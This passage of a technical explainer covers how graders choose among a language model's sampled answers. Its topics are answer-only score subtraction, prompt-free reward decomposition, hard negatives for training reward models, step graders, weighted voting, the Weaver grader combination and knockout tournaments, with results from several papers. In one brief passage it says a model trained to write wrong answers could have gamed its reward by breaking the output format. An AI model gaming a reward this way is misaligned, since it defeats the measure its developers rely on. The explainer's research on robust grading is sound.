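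Whether the subtraction helps therefore depends on how the wrong answers are produced. If common answers are no more likely to be correct than rare ones, removing their advantage makes sense. Test writers can try to ensure this by writing plausible wrong options for multiple-choice questions. When candidates are sampled from a model, however, the common answers may be more likely to be correct.

### Reward models without the question

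A reward model's answer-only score can also contain evidence of correctness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had graders choose among solutions to math problems after removing the question or replacing it with one from another problem. The next table gives average accuracy on four math tests, with eight solutions per problem from a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

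| Input to the grader | Outcome grader | Step grader |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No grader, one solution | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The outcome grader kept 71 percent of its gain over a single solution when the question was removed, and the step grader kept 77 percent. A worked solution often repeats the numbers in the question, and an algebra mistake is visible without the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent. That is a weakness when a coherent solution answers the wrong question, but coherence still helps separate correct solutions from wrong ones.

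Subtracting the answer-only score would remove much of that help. Suppose correct solutions score 1.0 higher than wrong ones on average with the question and 0.7 higher without it. Subtraction then reduces the average difference to 0.3. If the scores follow bell curves, this improves pairwise accuracy only when subtraction also cuts their random variation to less than 30 percent of its original size. Xu and colleagues didn't test the subtraction itself.

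A less drastic option is to remove the effect of a single feature, such as length. *CoLD* (2025) trains a second network to estimate how much of a step grader's score comes from length alone, then subtracts that estimate and a separate length penalty from the score. If the estimate is accurate, the score still reflects how coherent the steps are.

### Splitting a reward into two parts

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, separate the part of a reward that depends on the prompt from the part that doesn't, to train better reward models. They first took pairs of answers that a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, had seen in training and replaced each pair's prompt with unrelated ones. The gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers stayed centred near its original value. This can happen because most pairs of answers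 appear with only one prompt in pairwise training, so a reward model can reduce its loss without using the prompt.

Write g(x) for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score under prompt x. Mao and colleagues split this gap into a prompt-free part d, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part g(x) − d. They choose d so that

average over prompts of sigmoid(g(x) − d) = 1/2.

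Removing d leaves the reward model with no average preference between the two answers across prompts, so any remaining preference comes from the particular prompt. Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. They require the prompt-related preference to carry no information about the average preference. Among the splits that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the most information in the prompt-related part.

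The estimate needs no second reward model:

1. The researchers sample other prompts from the dataset, and the reward model scores both answers under each of these and under the pair's own prompt.
2. They weight each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two answers. If they can't compute this, they give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others.
3. A program tries the middle of the possible range for d and computes the weighted average of sigmoid(g(x) − d).
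4. If the average is above 1/2, the program searches the upper half of the range, and otherwise the lower half. It repeats this until the range is very small.

Suppose the score gap between two answers is 3.0 under their own prompt and 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 under three others. The split between the part of the gap that depends on the prompt and the part that doesn't varies heavily with the weight given to the pair's own prompt.

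| Weight of the pair's own prompt | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 70% | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0 |

With a weight of 100 percent, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate because there is no evidence from other prompts that the preference depends on the prompt.

They also explain why they don't average each answer's scores over prompts. In their example, the first answer scores a million on 0.1 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the second scores 0 on that 0.1 percent and 1 on the rest. The first answer's average is about 1,000 and the second's is about 1, even though the second scores higher on 99.9 percent of prompts. The sigmoid limits the influence of any one prompt, and the condition above gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, which favours the second answer.

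### What training on the split changed

Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training pairs. At each step, a program computes the prompt-free gaps for a sample of pairs and sets a cut-off between small and large values. The reward model trains only on pairs whose gaps are below the cut-off. The program returns the other pairs to the pool and can draw them again a limited number of times.

If a reward model favours long answers, pairs whose chosen answer is longer have a large prompt-free gap, and more training on them would strengthen the bias. Pairs whose chosen answer is shorter have a negative gap, so training on them weakens the bias.

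The researchers built two difficult datasets to test this. In one, the chosen answer was longer in 80 percent of pairs. For the other, they took half of the pairs in an ordinary dataset and added altered copies. In each copy, they reversed the preference and changed the prompt to also ask for the longest or shortest possible response. The table gives average accuracy on the first RewardBench.

| Training data | Starting model | Ordinary training | Training with the split |
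|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly longer chosen answers | Llama-3.2-1B | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| Reversed copies added | Llama-3.2-1B | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| 300,000 ordinary pairs | Llama-3-8B | 72% | 82% |
| 300,000 ordinary pairs | Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% |

Ordinary training reached 52.0 percent without the reversed copies, so the method recovered nearly all of the loss the copies caused. It also beat RRM, a competing method that adds mismatched prompts and answers to the training data, on the ordinary pairs. RRM reached 77 percent there with the Llama model and 70 percent with Mistral.

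In another test, reward models chose the best of 32 answers, and a language model compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model. The length-adjusted win rate was 35.8 percent with ordinary training and 44.7 percent with the split. Neither test measures how often best-of-N returns a correct answer.

Mao and colleagues advise against using the prompt-related part as a score. Real reward models may not simply add the two parts together, and the estimates would then be inaccurate. Their results support a way of training reward models, but they don't show that subtracting the answer-only score improves selection.

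### Close decoys and the choice of neutral prompt

Even an accurate split can't rule out a decoy that closely fits the prompt. Suppose a third candidate in the opening example copies the correct answer except for one wrong sign, and scores 2.2 with the prompt and 0.5 without it. The difference is 1.7, which is higher than the correct answer's 1.5. The subtraction takes the same amount from both answers because they have nearly the same length and style.

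The RM-Bench answers about Schrödinger's cat include both kinds of decoy. The decoy that changes one word probably has almost the same answer-only score as the correct answer, so subtracting that score would hardly change the gap between them. Subtraction could move the longer decoy below the correct answer if the decoy scored higher because of its extra length.

The result also depends on the choice of neutral prompt. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, removing the question barely hurt selection, but replacing it with another problem's question made the graders useless. Changing only the numbers in the question often changed the scores more than substituting an unrelated question did. A score under a different prompt therefore partly measures how badly the answer fits that prompt, which can vary between candidates.

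*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) describes a similar problem with PMI. In the experiment, language models hint at a hidden pair of objects by choosing from a fixed menu of descriptions. Huynh's original neutral prompt left out the menu, which he later judged a mistake because the probability of each description depends on whether the model sees a menu and how many options it lists. The corrected neutral prompt keeps the menu and removes only the details of the task.

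PMI, raw log-probability and average log-probability per token selected the same option only about 60 percent of the time. Hints from OLMo-2-7B were statistically indistinguishable from random choices under PMI, but clearly better than random under the other two rules.

Formatting can matter as much as wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much higher Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B scored an answer under its own prompt than under a random one. This margin fell from 3.16 to 0.51 when they left out the chat format's end marker. A developer who wants to subtract answer-only scores should therefore compare several neutral prompts on labelled problems, and also test subtracting only a fraction of the score or none of it.

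## Training graders on plausible wrong answers

Subtracting the answer-only score does little against a decoy that differs from the correct answer by one sign. The grader has to learn to tell the two apart, and what it learns depends on the wrong answers in its training data. Hard negatives are decoys that developers train the grader to reject. Easy negatives, such as answers to unrelated prompts, take less work to collect, but the grader learns less from them.

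### Why easy negatives teach surface cues

Let Δ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The pairwise loss is −log sigmoid(Δ), and its slope with respect to Δ is −sigmoid(−Δ). Each pair therefore pushes Δ up with a strength of sigmoid(−Δ), the probability that the grader currently assigns to the rejected answer being better.

| Score gap Δ | Strength of the push |
|---|---|
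| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

Suppose a grader scores an answer by adding its polish and correctness, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. In every training pair, the correct answer is 5 units higher on polish and 1 unit higher on correctness than the wrong one. Each update changes the weights in proportion to these differences, so the weight on polish grows five times as fast. By the time the correct answer scores 5 points higher than the wrong one, the weights are 0.96 for polish and 0.19 for correctness, and learning has almost stopped.

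A decoy that is half a unit more polished than the correct answer but 1 unit less correct now scores 0.29 higher. Training on this pair would push the weights 85 times as hard as training on one of the easy pairs. It would also push them in a more useful direction, lowering the weight on polish and raising the weight on correctness.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, derive a general rule for the best weights in a grader that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal features. With a standard penalty on large weights, the best weights are proportional to the average of sigmoid(−Δ) × d, where d is the difference in features between the chosen and rejected answers. Their optimiser doesn't solve exactly this problem, so the rule is only a guide to what their graders learned.

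Those graders judge answers about images, mainly captions. In one run, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model using captions from other images as the wrong answers. It reached 99 percent accuracy on such pairs but only 55.9 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, a test of preferences between answers about images. The untrained model scored higher on that test. When most of the wrong captions were instead altered versions of the correct one, accuracy on the test was 58.2 percent. On its safety and bias questions, where scores depend heavily on answer length, accuracy was 22.4 percent with captions from other images and 45.1 percent with mostly altered ones.

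Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that a grader trained on negatives drawn from other images learns only how well a caption fits the image's topic, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). The grader can therefore give an accurate and an inaccurate caption on the same topic the same score.

High accuracy on the kind of pair used in training does not reveal such problems. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings, and every one reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy on those pairs. Choosing among them changed the benchmark result by only 0.03 percentage points.

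### The model's own wrong answers

The most direct source of hard negatives is the model whose answers the grader will judge. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier this way. In the running example, a developer could train the grader on all 475 correct-wrong pairs, and the wrong answers would be the kind it later has to score in best-of-N sampling.

Li and colleagues tried this with 3,462 automatically labelled pairs of right and wrong outputs to the same prompt. They then had graders choose among 16 captions for each image. The table gives the share of chosen captions that mention an object missing from the image, averaged over two sets of 500 images and two captioning models.

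| How the caption was chosen | Captions with a missing object |
|---|---|
| At random | 39% |
| The model's default caption, with no sampling | 37% |
| Grader trained on altered captions (8 billion parameters) | 40% |
| Grader trained on human captions against model captions | 42% |
| Grader trained on the models' own right and wrong outputs | 32% |
| Best possible choice | 8% |

Only the grader trained on the models' own outputs improved on the default caption. The same automatic rule labelled the training captions and measured the results, so the measured gain covers only objects the rule can detect. Captions could also have become less informative.

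For the fourth row, the researchers used a human's caption of each image as the chosen answer and the model's caption as the rejected one. The grader could therefore learn to recognise human writing without checking the image. On Multimodal RewardBench, where models wrote both answers, it scored 36 percent, well below chance. The same risk arises when a developer pairs textbook solutions with a model's failed attempts or sets thresholds on official proofs.

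The grader that chose the best captions scored lowest on VL-RewardBench, another test of preferences about images. It got 61.5 percent, compared with 67.9 percent for a grader of the same size trained on altered captions. On the reasoning part of a newer benchmark, MMRB2, the two scored about the same, at 53.9 and 53.3 percent. About 70 percent of the pairs from the models' own outputs came from question answering, so the grader had seen few examples of the caption errors that VL-RewardBench emphasises. A developer who relied on a benchmark made from other models' answers would have discarded the grader that chose the best captions. However, each result comes from a single training run.

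Many of the models' own errors are too obvious to be hard negatives, and they add little to training once the grader can tell them from correct answers. Pairs of correct and wrong answers are also scarce for very easy problems, which yield few wrong answers, and for very hard ones, which yield few correct answers. A new answering model may also require new pairs.

### Small edits to correct answers

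Editing a correct answer produces a plausible wrong one with the same author and nearly the same style. Li and colleagues changed a colour, number, size or position in human-written captions, so that "a red fence" might become "a blue fence". They also shuffled sentences and spliced in text from other captions. A program built 22,000 caption pairs in ten seconds without a model or an annotator.

A small grader on top of an unchanged 2-billion-parameter model scored 68 to 71 percent on VL-RewardBench when trained on 15,000 pairs with these edited captions as negatives, and 66 percent when trained on 15,000 public preference pairs made with AI feedback. However, the edited captions were longer, so the grader was trained on more than twice as much text.

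A test with planted errors shows why this grader chose captions no better than chance. The researchers added altered copies of captions, each with a single error, to each set of 16. Every grader ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93 percent of the time. But the average gap between their scores was only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores in the set, so other differences between captions could easily outweigh it. The graders had learned that an error makes a given caption worse, but that isn't enough to find the most accurate of 16 different captions.

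When an edit left the caption true, the 2-billion-parameter grader preferred the original only 51 percent of the time and the 8-billion-parameter grader only 29 percent, so the graders weren't simply detecting edits.

The choice of edits also affects what a grader learns. Li and colleagues trained one grader on edits that an image-matching model could detect and another on edits that it missed. The two graders were almost equally accurate on the main part of Multimodal RewardBench, at 60.3 and 59.7 percent. On VL-RewardBench, the first grader did better at judging invented content (78.4 against 72.0 percent) and the second did better at reasoning (63.4 against 56.8 percent).

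### Models trained to write convincing errors

A language model can also learn to write plausible wrong answers. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained a reward model on correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, which received the most reward for a wrong final answer with reasoning that both the reward model and a language-model judge rated highly. A correct answer received much less, and badly formatted output received a penalty. Without the penalty, the model could have made its answers count as wrong just by breaking the format.

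In one example, the reward model gave the convincing wrong solution a score of 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. A grader with these scores would learn about 300 times as much from pairing the correct solution with the convincing wrong one as from pairing it with the ordinary wrong one, according to the gradient formula.

Di and colleagues, however, used the decoys to train the answering model rather than a grader. They used direct preference optimization, with the model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests. The starting models in all three columns had already been trained by reinforcement learning.

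| Answering model | No further training | With ordinary wrong answers | With convincing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.4% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.1% | 28.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5% | 24.0% | 24.8% |

Ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse, while convincing ones helped by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. These results don't match the paper's abstract, which gives an average improvement of 2.03 percent over models trained by reinforcement learning.

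These decoys might help a grader more than they helped the answering models, but they are biased, because the second model learns to write whatever errors a particular reward model misses. According to an automated check, its mistakes were mostly wrong facts, theorems and definitions, whereas ordinary mistakes were mostly faulty logic. A grader trained only on these decoys could miss the logical mistakes that are more common in ordinary wrong answers.

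### High-scoring wrong answers and mislabelled examples

To get hard negatives without writing any, a developer can score the candidates with the current grader and train on the wrong answers that score highest. In the running example, an average correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.5. Pairing these two gives a push of 0.82, compared with 0.27 when the same correct answer is paired with an average wrong one.

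This method is also more likely than random selection to pick correct answers that were mislabelled as wrong. An automatic check might reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Suppose it wrongly rejects one of the five correct candidates, so 96 are now labelled "wrong". A negative chosen at random has a 1 percent chance of being the mislabelled one. If the developer takes the highest-scoring of the 96, the chance is about 8 percent. It is 33 percent with a better grader, which scores correct answers 2 higher than wrong ones on average. A better grader therefore selects a correct answer as its hardest negative more often, and training then lowers the score of an answer the grader had rightly scored high.

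*HSRM* found on rechecking that automatic rules reject some correct answers. Rechecking the labels of the highest-scoring negatives before training would catch many of these errors with little work.

Di and colleagues measured how much it hurts a model to label correct answers as wrong during training. In a separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without earlier reinforcement learning, training with convincing wrong answers as negatives raised average math accuracy from 33.3 to 34.5 percent. When the model that wrote the negatives was no longer required to reach a wrong answer, so that some negatives could be correct, accuracy fell to 27.0 percent. The experiment tested a model that answers problems, and the effect on a grader might be smaller or larger.

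Edits can fail in a similar way, because changing a wrong caption may make it right. Li and colleagues consider an idealised edit that always makes correct content incorrect and incorrect content correct. If a share η of the original captions is correct, the best score gap between a correct and an incorrect version is log(η/(1 − η)), which is 2.2 when 90 percent are correct. The grader still learns to score correct versions higher as long as more than half of the originals are correct, but errors in the originals limit the gap.

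Always choosing the hardest negatives has another cost. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study training pairs in which the chosen answer is the best of N samples and the rejected one is either a random sample or the worst. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a separate random sample. If no single answer is common, the score gap that training aims for between two answers is

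(N − 1) × log(F/F′),

where F and F′ are their quantiles among all the model's answers. With N = 16, answers at the 99th and 50th percentiles end up 10.2 apart, but answers at the 99th and 90th only 1.4 apart. The gap depends on how many sampled answers fall between the two. A larger N widens every gap, but it also fills the training data with comparisons between the best answers and much weaker ones.

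Pukdee and colleagues advise developers to sample more answers that score between the correct solutions and the plausible wrong ones. They tested this on GSM8K by pairing a correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Adding more high-scoring answers to the training samples lowered accuracy, while removing some middle-scoring ones raised it. The original training samples and the correct answers in the test pairs both averaged about 25, while the wrong answers averaged about 15. The extra high-scoring answers added few samples between 15 and 25, where the grader had to learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Developers therefore need to know how plausible wrong answers score before deciding which answers to add.

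The best number of samples to draw per pair depends on the number of pairs. On synthetic data, choosing the best of eight samples worked better than choosing the better of two when there were few pairs, but was up to 10 percentage points worse with 131,072 pairs. On real chat data, drawing more samples also helped when there were few pairs, but drawing fewer never became the better choice as pairs were added. A reward model picked the best chat answers, so a new grader trained on these pairs would learn that model's mistakes.

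### Wrong answers as a way to label steps

Wrong answers can also help label the steps of a solution. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, use a language model's probabilities to measure whether a step makes the correct answer more likely relative to plausible wrong ones. The score of a step is

(rise in log P(correct answer)) − (average rise in log P(wrong answer)),

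where each rise compares the log-probability with and without the step. If a step raises the correct answer's log-probability by 2.0 and those of the wrong answers by 1.5 on average, it scores 0.5. A step that raises the correct answer's by 1.0 and lowers the others by 0.5 scores 1.5.

A language model proposes four wrong answers per problem, preferably from mistaken intermediate results. If the model keeps producing the correct answer, the method changes a sign or an operator instead. Lee and colleagues used this method to label the steps of 80,000 solutions, then trained a 4-billion-parameter step grader on the labels. The wrong answers never appear as rejected answers in training pairs.

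Removing either half of the formula shows how much the wrong answers contribute. The second column below measures how well the grader ranks correct steps above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance level. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none.

| Step labels based on | Ranking of steps | ProcessBench score | MATH-500 accuracy, best-of-8 |
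|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0.419 | 15.5 | 41.6% |
| Wrong answers only | 0.725 | 24.7 | 40.8% |
| Both | 0.765 | 39.5 | 50.4% |

With the correct answer alone, the grader ranked steps worse than chance, likely because a bad step can make any short numerical answer more probable by bringing the solution closer to its end. Subtracting the rise in probability for wrong answers removes this effect. The paper's main results give lower figures for the full method, 34.6 on ProcessBench and 48.2 percent on MATH-500, so the benefit of using both correct and wrong answers may be smaller than the table shows.

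Results with one, two and four wrong answers differed by only a few points, and using one gave the best accuracy on MATH-500. Lee and colleagues suggest that averaging over more wrong answers mixes easy ones with the hardest.

Training on the older step labels, which count how many of eight attempts to finish the solution from that step succeed, gave 27.7 on ProcessBench and 45.4 percent on MATH-500. The new labels took 16 percent as much time and 2 percent as many generated tokens. But with a loss that ranks steps against each other, the older labels did better on ProcessBench, scoring 37.9 against 35.6 for the new ones.

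### Final answers, steps and written reasoning

Unlike a final-answer label, a step label can show a grader where a single wrong sign occurs in a 20-step solution. None of these studies tests final-answer graders, step graders and graders that reason in writing on the same hidden errors, so the evidence comes from separate tests.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained the same kind of grader with different labels. The best-of-N results are averages over six answering models and sample counts from 8 to 128. In the search test, the grader repeatedly chose which partial solutions to continue.

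| Training labels | Best-of-N accuracy | Search accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to final-answer labels barely helped graders choose among finished solutions, but it improved their score at finding the first error by 9.6 points. The training data had three solutions with final-answer labels for each one with step labels, which may partly explain why step labels alone did poorly in the first two tests.

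Their grader estimates two probabilities at each step: that the step breaks sound reasoning and that it repairs an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is sound after step t is

p_t = p_(t−1) × (1 − break) + (1 − p_(t−1)) × repair.

If the reasoning so far has a 0.95 probability of being sound, and the next step has a 0.6 probability of breaking sound reasoning and a 0.1 probability of repairing broken reasoning, the probability that the reasoning is sound falls to 0.385. Ten more steps, each with a break probability of 0.01 and a repair probability of 0.02, raise it only to 0.46, so one hidden error lowers the final score.

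Lee and colleagues choose solutions by averaging step scores, which can hide the same error. A solution with 19 steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.10 averages 0.91, higher than a correct solution with every step scored 0.90. Their grader also found the first wrong step in only 16 to 36 percent of incorrect solutions across the four parts of ProcessBench.

Using a step grader to choose solutions can even lower accuracy. Gan and colleagues trained one only on step labels and had it score each step separately. The solutions it chose from a DeepSeek reasoning model were correct 46.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for a single sample. Its human labels stopped at the first error, so it had little chance to learn that later steps can correct a mistake, as often happens in reasoning models' solutions.

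The evidence on written reasoning concerns preferences between whole answers. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) gave graders rubrics, checklists of questions about an answer, and tested them on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer has the more polished style. On 300 pairs, a grader built on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0 percent of the time without a rubric, 74.7 percent with a good one and 49.3 percent with a poor one. The figure for good rubrics is optimistic because GPT-5, which sorted the rubrics by quality, had access to the correct answer. The drop with poor rubrics shows that reasoning can lead a grader to choose the wrong answer if it checks the wrong things.

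Training a grader to reason before judging doesn't always help. Training on 5,000 examples raised the average accuracy of a grader based on Tulu3-8B-SFT across four benchmarks from 45.3 to 55.0 percent, but barely changed that of Qwen3-8B, which went from 75.0 to 74.7 percent.

Kawabata and Sugawara improved both graders by using misleading rubrics as hard negatives. For each training pair, they wrote 16 rubrics and kept the two that moved the grader furthest towards the right choice and furthest towards the wrong one. They trained one model to write the helpful kind and the grader to ignore the misleading kind. Average accuracy rose to 78.5 percent with Qwen3-8B and 58.3 percent with Tulu3. The Tulu3 grader had reached 70.4 percent with rubrics from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so learning to reject bad rubrics didn't make up for a shortage of good ones.

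## Selection rules that use more than the highest score

Even a grader trained on hard negatives will sometimes score a decoy above every correct answer, and best-of-N then returns the decoy. Other selection rules also use how often each final answer appears, the scores of other graders, or side-by-side comparisons. The following eight candidates for one math problem show how these rules differ. The correct answer is 12, and scores run from 0 to 1.

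| Candidate | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 12 (correct) | 0.90 |
| 3 | 12 (correct) | 0.80 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.10 |

Best-of-N returns 18.

### Voting by final answer

Majority voting returns the most common final answer and doesn't use the grader's scores. Here that answer is 15, which is also wrong. In the running example, the five correct candidates win the vote only if every wrong answer appears fewer than five times among the other 95. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this problem, because the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, and on some prompts that answer is wrong. Voting also needs final answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for essays or proofs.

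Score-weighted voting adds up the scores for each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. On the list, 12 gets 1.70, 15 gets 1.20 and 18 gets 0.95, so the rule returns 12, the correct answer. A decoy with one very high score loses if no other candidate repeats it, and a common mistake loses if its scores are low. The rule fails when a wrong answer is both common and fairly well scored. If candidates 4 to 6 each scored 0.60, their shared wrong answer would win with a total of 1.80.

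These sums need scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. Adding 1 to every score on the list changes the totals to 3.70 for 12 and 4.20 for 15, so the wrong answer, 15, wins. Weighting each vote by e^(λ × score) avoids this, because adding a constant to every score multiplies every weight by the same factor. This is majority voting when λ = 0 and best-of-N when λ is very large. On the list, any λ between about 0.9 and 7.6 returns 12, but a developer would need labelled prompts to find a good value.

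A model can also read its own candidates and choose one. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), Mirzaei compared this method with a majority vote on the same eight solutions to each problem. Three Qwen2.5 models answered 150 problems from each of two tests.

| Model size | Test | Model's own choice | Majority vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.0 |
| 1.5 billion | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 11.3 |
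| 3 billion | GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 5.3 |
| 3 billion | MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 17.3 |
| 7 billion | GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.0 |
| 7 billion | MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 1.3 |

The differences are statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Mirzaei writes that the penalty shrinks steadily with size, but the middle model has the biggest gap. Results from three small models in one older family are weak evidence of what a current large model would do.

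Part of the problem was position bias, since the smallest model picked the first candidate about three-quarters of the time. Mirzaei notes that scoring each candidate separately, or using a more detailed prompt, might work better. But none of the seven methods he tested, including self-criticism and debate between copies of a model, reliably beat majority voting at the same number of generated tokens.

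### Combining several graders

A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the bell-curve version of the running example, averaging four graders with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the scores. This has the same effect as widening the gap between the means from 1 to 2, and it raises the success rate of best-of-100 from 33 to 80 percent.

Averaging graders doesn't remove the errors they share. If four-ninths of the error variance is common to all the graders, the average of any number of them is at best as good as one grader with a gap of 1.5, and best-of-100 succeeds at most 58 percent of the time.

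Graders also differ in quality, so a plain average can give too much weight to poor ones. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) propose Weaver, which weights graders by their estimated reliability. It converts every score to accept or reject, discards the least useful graders and combines the remaining verdicts with Bayes' rule.

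Suppose a strong grader accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, and its rejection divides them by 9. For a weak grader that accepts 60 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, the factor is only 1.5. If the strong grader accepts candidate 2 on the list and rejects candidate 1, while two weak graders do the opposite, candidate 1 has two acceptances and candidate 2 has one. But Bayes' rule multiplies candidate 1's odds by 1.5 × 1.5/9, or 0.25, and candidate 2's by 9/(1.5 × 1.5), or 4, so candidate 2, the correct answer, is selected.

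Weaver estimates these rates mostly without labels, from how often the graders agree. Write p for the base rate, a_i for the share of correct answers that grader i accepts, and f_i for its false acceptance rate. If two graders' errors are independent, the covariance of their verdicts is

p(1 − p)(a_i − f_i)(a_j − f_j).

Two graders therefore agree more often than chance only if both can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Three graders give three such equations, which are enough to find each a_i − f_i if the graders are better than chance. The overall acceptance rate of grader i, pa_i + (1 − p)f_i, then gives a_i and f_i separately. Weaver fits the equations for all pairs of graders at once and needs labels for about 1 percent of the data, mainly to estimate p.

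Graders that accept the same plausible wrong answers agree more often, so Weaver overestimates their reliability. It also counts their verdicts as independent evidence, although a verdict that only duplicates another adds no information, as with repeated judgements.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers per question, and Weaver combined 33 reward models and language-model judges.

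| Selection rule | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closes about four-fifths of the gap between taking the first answer and perfect selection. Its 18.6-point lead over the plain average comes only partly from its weights, because Weaver used 33 graders and the average used ten. When both methods used the same graders, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

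The gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added more graders, which they attribute to biases the graders share on hard questions. Weaver also performed poorly on AIMO 2024, a difficult math test on which the model produced few correct answers. Prompts like the running example may therefore benefit less than these averages suggest. Running 33 graders on every answer also takes a lot of computation, but a small model trained to reproduce the combined scores kept about 98 percent of the accuracy with a fraction of the computation.

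### Tournaments of direct comparisons

In a knockout tournament, a judge reads two candidates at a time and the winner goes on to the next round. If the best candidate wins each comparison with probability p, independently of the others, it survives m rounds with probability

p × p × … × p = p^m.

If the best candidate has a 76 percent chance of winning each comparison, it wins a three-round knockout tournament of eight candidates 44 percent of the time. With 128 candidates and seven rounds, it wins only 15 percent of the time.

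A tournament can still succeed if the best candidate loses, because any correct answer will do. If each candidate is correct with probability x, the winner of one match is correct with probability x² + 2x(1 − x)p. This is the earlier formula for best-of-2, except that p is now pairwise accuracy. The same formula applies to each later round, with x set to the previous round's result. With a base rate of 5 percent and p = 0.76, the share of correct answers rises to 7, 11, 16, 23, 33, 44 and 57 percent over seven rounds. Best-of-100 reached only 33 percent with a bell-curve grader of the same pairwise accuracy.

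The tournament does better here because the calculation assumes that the judge's errors about a decoy are independent from round to round. With independent comparisons and a randomly drawn bracket, the tournament returns 12 from the list about 67 percent of the time. If the judge always prefers candidate 1, the tournament returns 18 whatever the bracket. It also returns 18 if the judge decides each match by comparing two fixed scores, because the highest-scoring candidate then always wins, which makes the tournament a slower form of best-of-N.

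Direct comparison is therefore worth the extra computation when reading two answers together helps the judge see where they differ. In the training experiments by Shen and colleagues described earlier, it gained about 5 points over separate scores. The same advantage should help a judge that selects answers.

Training can make a comparative judge much more accurate. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 pairs of machine-learning programs that had already been run, to predict which program in a pair would score higher. On 12,438 other pairs, it was right 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 53 to 62 percent for general language models. When both programs in a pair were new to it, it was right 71.5 percent of the time. The general models also compared programs in pairs, so the gain came from training on real results rather than from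 the pairwise format.

The same paper calculates how many more candidates a weaker judge needs to match a better one. The calculation assumes that true quality and the judge's scores follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Pairwise accuracy is then 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so accuracies of 79.4 and 61.5 percent correspond to correlations of about 0.80 and 0.35. When the judge picks from n candidates, the
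selected candidate's average quality is ρ times the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. With the better judge and 8 candidates, this average is 1.14 standard deviations above the mean. The weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match it.

A knockout can eliminate a good candidate after one mistaken comparison. Comparing every pair avoids this but takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates, against 99 in a knockout. A program can then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results and return the candidate with the highest fitted strength. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a fit to rank a coding agent's attempts for training. It gives strong preferences more weight and randomises the order within each pair to limit position bias.

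### Choosing cautiously among high scores

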